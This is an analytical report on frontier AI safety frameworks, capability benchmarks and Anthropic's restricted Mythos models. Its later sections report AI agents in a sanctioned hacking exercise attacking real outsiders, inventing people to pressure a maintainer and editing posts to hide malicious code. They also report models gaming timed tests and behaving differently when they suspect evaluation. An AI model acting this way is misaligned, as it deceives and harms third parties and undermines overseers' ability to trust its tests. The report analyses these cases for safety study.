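| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with the same result | 2+ |
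| AI research: acceleration | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| AI research: automation | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 |

Level 2+, which Google DeepMind added to RAND's scale, extends RAND's second level with protection against insiders and well-funded criminals, but not against the most capable states. Google DeepMind accepts that states might want to steal a model that is good at hacking, but argues that automated defences could limit the damage, so the benefits of stronger security would probably not outweigh the harm to innovation. It recommends level 4 for models that can fully automate AI research, because a thief with enough computing power could use one to quickly build something much more dangerous.

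Version 3.1 also introduced two "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and the other covers a model that understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. Cyberattacks have no tracked level. The tracked levels are similar to the warning levels that the LessWrong essay proposed for Anthropic, but Google DeepMind defines its levels by the size of the harm rather than by which bottlenecks a model removes.

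Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model before its first outside release, but it fully tests later versions only if they have changed enough to matter. A model could therefore cross a critical level between two full assessments. To prevent this, the company sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level and runs "early warning evaluations" to check whether a model has reached that threshold.

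The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level has to be larger than the progress a model can make between assessments. Suppose the critical level corresponds to 70% on some test, the alert threshold is 40%, and a model scores 39%. If the next fully tested version gains 15 points, it triggers the alert at 54% and the company has time to prepare. If it gains 35 points, it reaches 74% and the alert comes too late. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up.

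After an alert, Google DeepMind must assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response, but it does not have to add safeguards. If it decides that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may respond by updating the threshold that triggered the alert. This is reasonable when a test has proved too easy.

If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google DeepMind must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing it externally. Internal use and further development can continue without safeguards against misuse, although the security requirement still applies. At the critical levels for AI research, the safety case must also cover high-risk internal use. The security levels are recommendations, and Google DeepMind can accept a lower one if it judges that protection adequate, for example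 because it matches what other companies give similar models.

### The same hacking model under both frameworks

Harrier, the invented model from earlier, breaks into reasonably well-defended company networks without human help. This ability almost exactly matches OpenAI's definition of High in cybersecurity, so placing Harrier at that level doesn't require estimating how many criminals would use it or how much they would steal.

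Google DeepMind would need such an estimate because its level depends on additional expected harm. In the earlier calculation, Harrier added $22 million of damage a year when offered as a public service. Google DeepMind may define severe harm differently from OpenAI, but even if its threshold were as low as $100 billion, Harrier's added damage would be about 4,500 times too small.

| Model | Under OpenAI's framework | Under Google DeepMind's framework |
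|---|---|---|
| Harrier | High: stronger security in development, misuse safeguards before release, misbehaviour safeguards before large-scale internal use | Probably below the critical level: no duties from the cyber level |
| Astra | Critical: safeguards throughout development as well | Probably at the critical level: security level 2+, and safeguards with a safety case before outside release |

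Astra would probably meet both companies' definitions, since attacks on widely used browsers and operating systems could do damage on a very large scale. But Google DeepMind has only one cyber level, so Astra would be in the same class as a model that had barely reached it. No cyber rule would require Google DeepMind to have safeguards against misuse during development. The company's tracked level for stealth might lead it to monitor internal use, but for a different reason.

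A model could also reach Google DeepMind's level without clearly reaching OpenAI's. If it cannot finish an attack alone but makes a few expert teams much better at attacking power grids, it might add severe expected harm without automating anything.

OpenAI's definition is easier to test, and a company cannot avoid it by assuming that few people will misuse its model. Google DeepMind's definition is closer to the purpose of the rules, but it depends on a very uncertain estimate made by the company that wants to sell the model. For hacking, a definition based on ability seems the better trigger because testers can directly observe whether an attack works.

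### When a rival releases a similar model without safeguards

OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

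*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* presents the clause as a sign of growing competitive pressure. The clause could let the least careful company set the standard. Suppose three companies have similar models, and their safeguards block 99%, 95% and 50% of harmful requests. If the first two had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above 50% and still be more protective than the third. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, and it should work if criminals can already get everything they want from the third company. It works less well if that company's model is slightly weaker, or if the authorities later shut it down, because the other two would then be the main source of help for criminals.

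The defence is that safeguards can also cause harm. If attackers had an equivalent of Astra without safeguards, defenders outside Daybreak Blue would have to respond using a model that refuses nearly all requests for a sample attack. Loosening the restrictions might then make everyone safer. This argument is good in the case of hacking, where defenders need much the same abilities as attackers. It is weaker for biological weapons, because far fewer people have a legitimate need for the blocked help and weaknesses in the human body can't be fixed with a software update.

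Google DeepMind builds the same idea into its ordinary assessments rather than a separate clause. When it decides whether a release is acceptable, it can consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, and it can lower its recommended security for the same reason. It also warns that some protections do little for society unless every relevant company adopts them.

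OpenAI's clause is the more accountable of the two approaches because the company must announce when it uses it. But when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for any release, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce that. For Astra, OpenAI argued that its safeguards were strong enough and did not cite a rival's carelessness.

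### Outside assessments

OpenAI announced version 2 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), saying it had strengthened the requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay written soon afterwards, says the new version explains more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together and deals much better with the danger of a misbehaving model inside the company. But it argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI never says how confident it must be that its safeguards work. It also raises concerns about the cyber thresholds, because cybersecurity is the only category that requires safeguards against misbehaviour.

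The Hugging Face accident supports the second worry. OpenAI requires those safeguards at High for "large-scale internal deployment", and a hacking test may not count as one. OpenAI has acknowledged that it concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest activities. The accident happened in work it had considered less risky.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls version 3.1 an improvement, mainly because of the tracked levels and the stricter security level 2+. It calls the new governance section thin and criticizes the company for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability. The section says that Google has clearly allocated responsibilities across the organization, but it does not say who holds them. Elsewhere the framework leaves release decisions to an "appropriate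 governance function", whereas OpenAI at least names a committee and says who can overrule it.

OpenAI has said that its revised framework will cover training as well as release. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* already grouped the company's safeguards by stage: sandboxes to contain models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misbehaviour after release.

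## Ranking models by a single score

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test for each danger separately, so their levels do not show which of two models is more capable overall. A rule about "the most advanced models" needs a single scale for comparing all models. Of the two kinds in wide use, one measures ability by the length of task a model can complete, and the other combines scores from many benchmarks.

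### Time horizons

METR, the nonprofit that compared company safety policies, also estimates a "time horizon" for leading models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model should complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours.

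METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on short tasks to nearly zero on long ones:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, and h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, determines how sharply P falls each time t doubles.

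If a model has a 60-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6, a four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so P = 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, and dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 60 minutes halved 2.3 times, or about 12 minutes. The 99% horizon would be 18 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

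A model with a 50% horizon can reliably complete some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By May 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR's update, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra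 can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be 17 hours or 92. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or more than four months of progress at the current pace.

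A model's score also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, its horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% to 57%. METR staff warned in another note (2026) that horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

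### Combining many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how hard each benchmark is from the scores of the models tested on it, rather than from how long humans take. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded and helped to write, though Epoch AI controls the index.

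Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which has the same S-shape as METR's:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

This puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 130. An old model scores 50% on the easy test, so its ability is 130. A second model scores 80% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. Its ability must be 13.9 points above the easy test's difficulty and 13.9 below the hard test's, so its ability is about 144 and the hard test's difficulty is about 158. A new model that takes only the hard test and scores 50% therefore has an ability of about 158, nearly 28 points above the old model.

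Epoch AI does this for all the models and benchmarks at once, also estimating the slopes, to find the values that best explain the whole table of scores. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The numbers are meaningful only relative to each other, so a score of 160 does not correspond to any level of human ability.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed the leaders on 23 October:

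| Model | Developer | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 168 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 166 |

By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among earlier models it rose by 6 points a year. Epoch AI fitted these trends to data from 1 September 2026 and projected a top score of about 167 for late October, with a 90% range of 164 to 173. The leading models scored 169, within that range.

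### How far open-weight models lag

The index can also express the gap between two models in months, which is useful for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Mantell and Stewart report this gap on a version of the index limited to cybersecurity. The best open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 160. Its score was between those of GPT-5.4 (157), from March, and GPT-5.5 (162), from April, so it was six to seven months behind. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

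The lag may be shorter for general ability. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 and scored 157 on the general index. Its developer, Moonshot, is a Chinese company that usually publishes its models' weights. The first model to score higher, GPT-5.4 Pro, had come out four and a half months earlier.

A lag of this size limits how long a company's safeguards can keep an ability out of general use. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical in cybersecurity, came out in September 2026 and scores 171 on the cyber index. If the lag holds, an open-weight model with the same score will appear in about March or April 2027, and its users will be able to remove its protections. That model might not match Astra's skill at breaking into browsers, but governments and software companies would be unwise to plan on having much longer.

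### Saturated tests and wide margins

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. For example, Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic considered GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, saturated when Mythos 5 scored 94%. Mythos 5 also scored 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra saturated two more benchmarks. It scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Some tests of AI research ability are also saturated.

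Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on the set-up. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported 63% with one set-up and 99% with a new adapter between the model and the test. Astra therefore saturates the test with the adapter, but not in every set-up.

Harder tests still separate the leading models. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Mantell and Stewart describe a benchmark based on the strategy game *Slay the Spire*. Astra wins 98% of games at the base difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. Test designers can often make a saturated test useful again by making it harder, as long as someone can still mark the answers.

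A saturated benchmark adds little to the index. Scores are also less certain the farther they are from GPT-5, one of the two fixed points. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September, the 90% interval for GPT-5.1, which scored close to GPT-5, was 2.3 points wide. The interval for Claude Fable 5, then the highest-scoring model, was 6.4 points wide, from 159.3 to 165.8. At 14 points a year, 6.4 points is more than five months of progress. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored within 1.5 points of Fable 5, so their order means little.

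METR has said much the same about time horizons. Errors tend to affect similar models in the same way, so a comparison between two of them is somewhat more precise than either score alone. Even so, METR sees little reason to care whether a new model's time horizon is just below the previous best or 20% above it.

### Who counts as frontier

Two definitions of the frontier use a ranking like these but allow a lag of a year. For its membership rule, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit, defines a frontier model in *Our mission* as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities. Brundage and colleagues also accept systems up to a year behind the best.

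On the Epoch index, the two rules give almost the same result. On 1 September 2026, the best model that had been public for a year was GPT-5, at 150. About 40 newer models from ten developers scored higher, including some small, cheap ones. That is a large group to call "frontier". Kumar and Manning's relative threshold for training compute would cover only 14 to 16 models a year.

The Forum made its definition broad so that more companies could contribute to its work. A broad definition makes sense for membership but less sense for a rule that imposes expensive duties. Brundage and colleagues address this by setting a higher goal for some companies in the class than for others. They describe four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor can verify without relying on the company. They recommend the first level, equal to the best current practice, for frontier AI in general.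 The second, which requires more access to non-public information, is a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

The definitions differ more in unusual cases. Harrier, the invented hacking model, might score only 145 on a general index, which would put it more than a year behind. The Forum's rule could still include it, because a hacking test measures a high-risk ability. A model available only to selected customers does not raise the Forum's bar, because it is not widely deployed, but it could count as the state of the art under Brundage and colleagues' definition.

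Both rules also depend on continued progress. If no company released a better model for a year, the class would shrink to roughly the single best model. That would be an odd result if companies had paused because their models were dangerous.

### Different models with similar scores

Two models with the same score can differ greatly in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. Suppose a hypothetical model, Kestrel, guesses on only 5%, and both models answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the remaining 300, Astra would give 177 wrong answers and Kestrel 15, and both would decline to answer the rest.

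Many benchmarks would give the two models the same score in this example, because they count only correct answers. They may even reward guessing, since some guesses are right. A doctor or an engineer who relies on the answers would much prefer Kestrel.

A single score also hides differences between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down the Epoch index by subject. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Yet the two models tied at 62 on the Artificial Analysis (2026) coding index, which is itself an average of different tests. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by seven points on that index despite doing worse on one component. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a set of 206 professional tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) but did badly at software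 engineering.

Most of these benchmarks have answers that a computer can check, so they leave out much ordinary work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. They did well at coding and data analysis but worse at designing experiments and interpreting the results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newer models that lead the index also fell short of the standard for employees. METR's November update included similar tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America.

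The two results come from small sets of tasks, and organizations that study AI are not typical employers. Still, they are good evidence that a week-long horizon does not mean a model can do a week of any job.

### Whether the scores show a natural break

The Epoch index shows no clear, lasting gap between groups of models, which makes a tier boundary harder to defend. Two of OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, each raised the record by more than 6 points in late 2024, but within months other models had scores in those gaps. From March 2025 to June 2026, eleven models set new records, none by more than 3.2 points, which is half the width of the interval around Fable 5's score.

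Scores on individual tests do appear to leap, often because of how the tests work. ARC-AGI, an earlier test in the same series as ARC-AGI-3, has a steep slope on the Epoch index, so a model needs only about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on the test. At 14 points a year, the best models gain that much in about 11 months. Judged by this test alone, they would appear to go from failing to passing within a year, even though their general ability had risen at its usual rate.

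Time horizons can mislead in the same way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

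The smoothness may also come partly from the method. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's logistic curve almost guarantees a steady trend whenever a new model solves one more task. The Epoch index has a similar curve built in, so its agreement with METR is only partly independent evidence. Neither method is well suited to detecting a sudden new ability that few of its tests cover. No break is visible in general ability, but the evidence cannot rule one out in a particular skill.

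A legislature could still choose a threshold, but it would need some other reason for the number, and the scale might change afterwards. If the threshold were 165 on the Epoch index, Claude Fable 5.1 would have crossed it without any change to the model. It scored 164 in Lee's breakdown and 166 in October because Epoch AI updates its estimates as new results come in.

A single score is better suited to deciding when to start testing for particular dangers. Testing should start well below the score that causes concern, as with Google DeepMind's alert threshold. If regulators were worried about models that score 180 and assessed each developer every six months, they would need to start testing at 170, to allow about 7 points for progress between assessments and 3 for error.

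## Claude Mythos, a model first released only to selected users

General rankings show no lasting gap between groups of models, but Anthropic thought it had seen one in hacking ability. On 7 April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not offer to the public, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

### Who got access, and why

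Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 large organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, mainly to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

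Anthropic argued that restricting access to Mythos Preview would give defenders a head start. The model had found thousands of security flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Attackers could use the same skill, and Anthropic expected other developers to build models with it before long, perhaps including some who would not release them safely. Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview more widely, but it hoped to release later models of the same class once it had filters that could block the most dangerous output. It would try those filters on a weaker model first.

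Anthropic's own thresholds played no part in the decision. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has none for hacking, and Anthropic stated that the policy did not require it to withhold the model. OpenAI's framework does have tiers for hacking, and it would have rated Mythos Preview at least High, since the model automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers. The model's reported successes against major browsers and operating systems come close to OpenAI's definition of Critical, a label OpenAI applied to Astra five months later.

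Anthropic monitored partners' use of the model but did not block their requests. Its classifiers detected three kinds of use: those that are almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; risky work that sometimes has a good purpose, such as building a sample attack; and everyday security tasks, such as looking for flaws. For a general release, Anthropic planned to block the first kind and most of the second.

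### What the model could do

The best outside evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

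A real attack combines many such steps, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress as it neared that limit, so an attacker with more money might do better.

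The network was an easy target because nobody defended it and the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, of a site with industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office systems rather than the industrial ones. Anthropic describes another outside test, in which the model found no new way out of an up-to-date, properly configured sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs safely).

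Anthropic ran its own test of Mythos Preview on a version of the Firefox browser with known flaws and several protections removed. The model had to choose a promising flaw and turn it into a working attack. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had managed this only twice in several hundred earlier attempts, while Mythos Preview did it reliably. Nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, but it still did much better than the older models when Anthropic removed those flaws.

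The improvement extended to software and research:

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws in open-source software (1,507 tasks) | 83% | 67% |
| The Last Ones: average steps completed, out of 32 | 22 | 16 |
| The Last Ones: complete attacks, out of 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Speeding up code that trains a language model | 52 times faster | 34 times faster |
| Writing a compiler: complex checks passed | 77% | 66% |
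| Rediscovering the key ideas of an unpublished machine-learning project | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the unofficial site claudefa.st gives Mythos Preview a score of 93.9%.

In the last test in the table, the model rediscovered ideas that the researchers estimated would take an experienced engineer between several days and a week to find and test. But they also found the model overconfident and poor at judging its own ideas, and they noted that the task was unusually easy to check. Anthropic's staff saw similar weaknesses. After speeding up one program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran the same code to try to get a lucky measurement. In the test on training code, it moved the work outside the timed part. Anthropic left such runs out of the scores.

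### One model, two configurations

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model as both the restricted Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5. Fable 5's filters cover hacking and biology, and the requests they catch go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5 performs far better than both. Other classifiers flag attempts to distil the model or to build competing frontier models. Outside these areas, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 get similar scores.

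Assigning this model to a single tier requires specifying the configuration. The two configurations are identical in training compute and on any test of ability with the safeguards off. But when tiers are based on how much a model would help a criminal with an ordinary account, Fable 5 belongs with Opus 4.8. The added harm from the invented model Harrier also depended on the form of release. A tier based on misuse therefore depends on the configuration and its users as much as on the model.

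This separation lasts only while the filters work and the weights stay secret. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's classifiers would in effect have Mythos 5. Anthropic believes breaking the cyber safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible. A thief who copied the weights would not need to bypass the classifiers. Access rules can reasonably depend on the configuration, but security for the weights has to match what the model can do without safeguards.

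The group of selected users has also grown. By 2 June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The US government interrupted access to Mythos 5 soon after its release. On 6 October, Anthropic opened a programme in which security teams can apply for three levels of access. Every level includes the company's most capable models, so the levels classify users rather than models.

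Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026. It shares its underlying model with the public Fable 5.2, and both vetted security teams and vetted life scientists can apply to use it. It costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares it with two earlier models:

| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5, safeguards off |
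|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 76.3% | 61.7% | 67.6% |
| Finding known software flaws again | 89.6% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Protein design | 85.1% | 79.1% | 82.6% |

The last column shows that Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's ordinary product line, surprisingly beat the restricted Mythos 5.1 on all three tests when run without safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was an improvement on Mythos 5, which had scored a little above Mythos Preview on cyber tasks. So by October, an Opus model probably had more of the ability that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April. The name "Mythos" now indicates who may use a model, and with which filters, more than how capable the model is.

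### The July 2026 incident

Anthropic warned in April that a better-behaved model could still be more dangerous. It compared Mythos Preview to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up harder climbs. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) said the model appeared to be the company's best-aligned so far, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what its developers intended. Anthropic still rated the risk of harmful independent action as "very low, but higher than for previous models", because the model was more capable and people gave it more freedom.

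On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* traces the data to a hacking exercise that the institute had run 122 times across seven models. In ten runs, a model acted against real people or organizations unconnected to the exercise. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, the next model in the series, and the other was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

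In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

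AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as it routinely did to measure the most a model could do, so the models did not break out of anything. Given those conditions, the software developer Simon Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". The exercise was also hard, nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to the agent within the intended limits. These are good reasons not to treat nine runs in 43 as a rate for ordinary use, but they don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

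A follow-up investigation makes the lenient reading harder to accept. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

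Vetting users keeps out people with bad intentions, but the incident shows that it does not stop a model from going beyond its instructions, even when the user is as trustworthy as a government institute that tests AI for safety. Trusted users also get the version with the fewest filters, so they need a way to contain the model and watch it as it works. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow this exercise live. It has since begun adding such monitoring, along with tighter limits on internet access.

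### Models that suspect a test

Newer models behaved better when researchers repeated the exercise. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models did better because of improved training or because they detected that they were in a test.

Mythos 5.2 has made that question more pressing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one AISI test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic has a stricter measure, in which an investigator examines the model's internal activity and an AI judge decides whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. It did in 43% of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), who reports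 these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task with an obvious chance to cheat, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers one artificial task, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But if the same thing happened in a company's safety tests, the tests could understate how often a model cheats in real use by a factor of nearly five.

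Test awareness can also make a model behave worse. Fable 5.2 behaved better when told that it was being measured, but Mythos 5 seems to have attacked people more readily once it had concluded that they were not real. Evaluators therefore cannot correct for test awareness by a fixed amount. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. That seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones is dangerous.

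A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects tiers based on ability less than tiers based on behaviour. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whether or not it suspected a test, although a model could still fail on purpose. Anthropic's sabotage threshold is affected more, because a company arguing that a capable model won't commit sabotage has to rely partly on the model's behaviour in tests.

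### Whether Mythos Preview was a new tier

The strongest evidence for a break from earlier trends comes from tests that measure progress over time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' 80% time horizon for hacking tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that Mythos Preview substantially exceeded this trend. AISI could not measure by how much, because the model solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. Anthropic also found an acceleration on its own version of the Epoch index. Its models had improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the latest period as before, depending on where it divided the two periods. The range is wide partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely.

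There is also a case that Mythos Preview continues an existing trend. AISI described it as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that it solved more than 85% of apprentice-level challenges, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. That comparison is weak, since easy tasks that every leading model can do don't show which is best. A better argument is that a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of completing a long task. If a model gets each of 32 steps right 95% of the time, it completes all of them in 19% of attempts. At 98%, it does so in 52%. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry some of them, but being "the first model to finish" may still reflect a modest improvement in reliability. The average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 16 to 22, a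 large gain but less striking than the rise from no complete attacks to three.

Others suspected a marketing motive. Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, a post on the blog of Airbus's security business, urged readers to look past the marketing to the practical burdens of using such a model. Anthropic did stand to gain, because calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity and its partners would become paying customers once their free use ran out. But security companies also have products to sell, and marketing cannot explain the results from AISI, a government body that ran its own tests. Anthropic's commercial interest is a better reason to discount its broader claims than to doubt that the model could hack.

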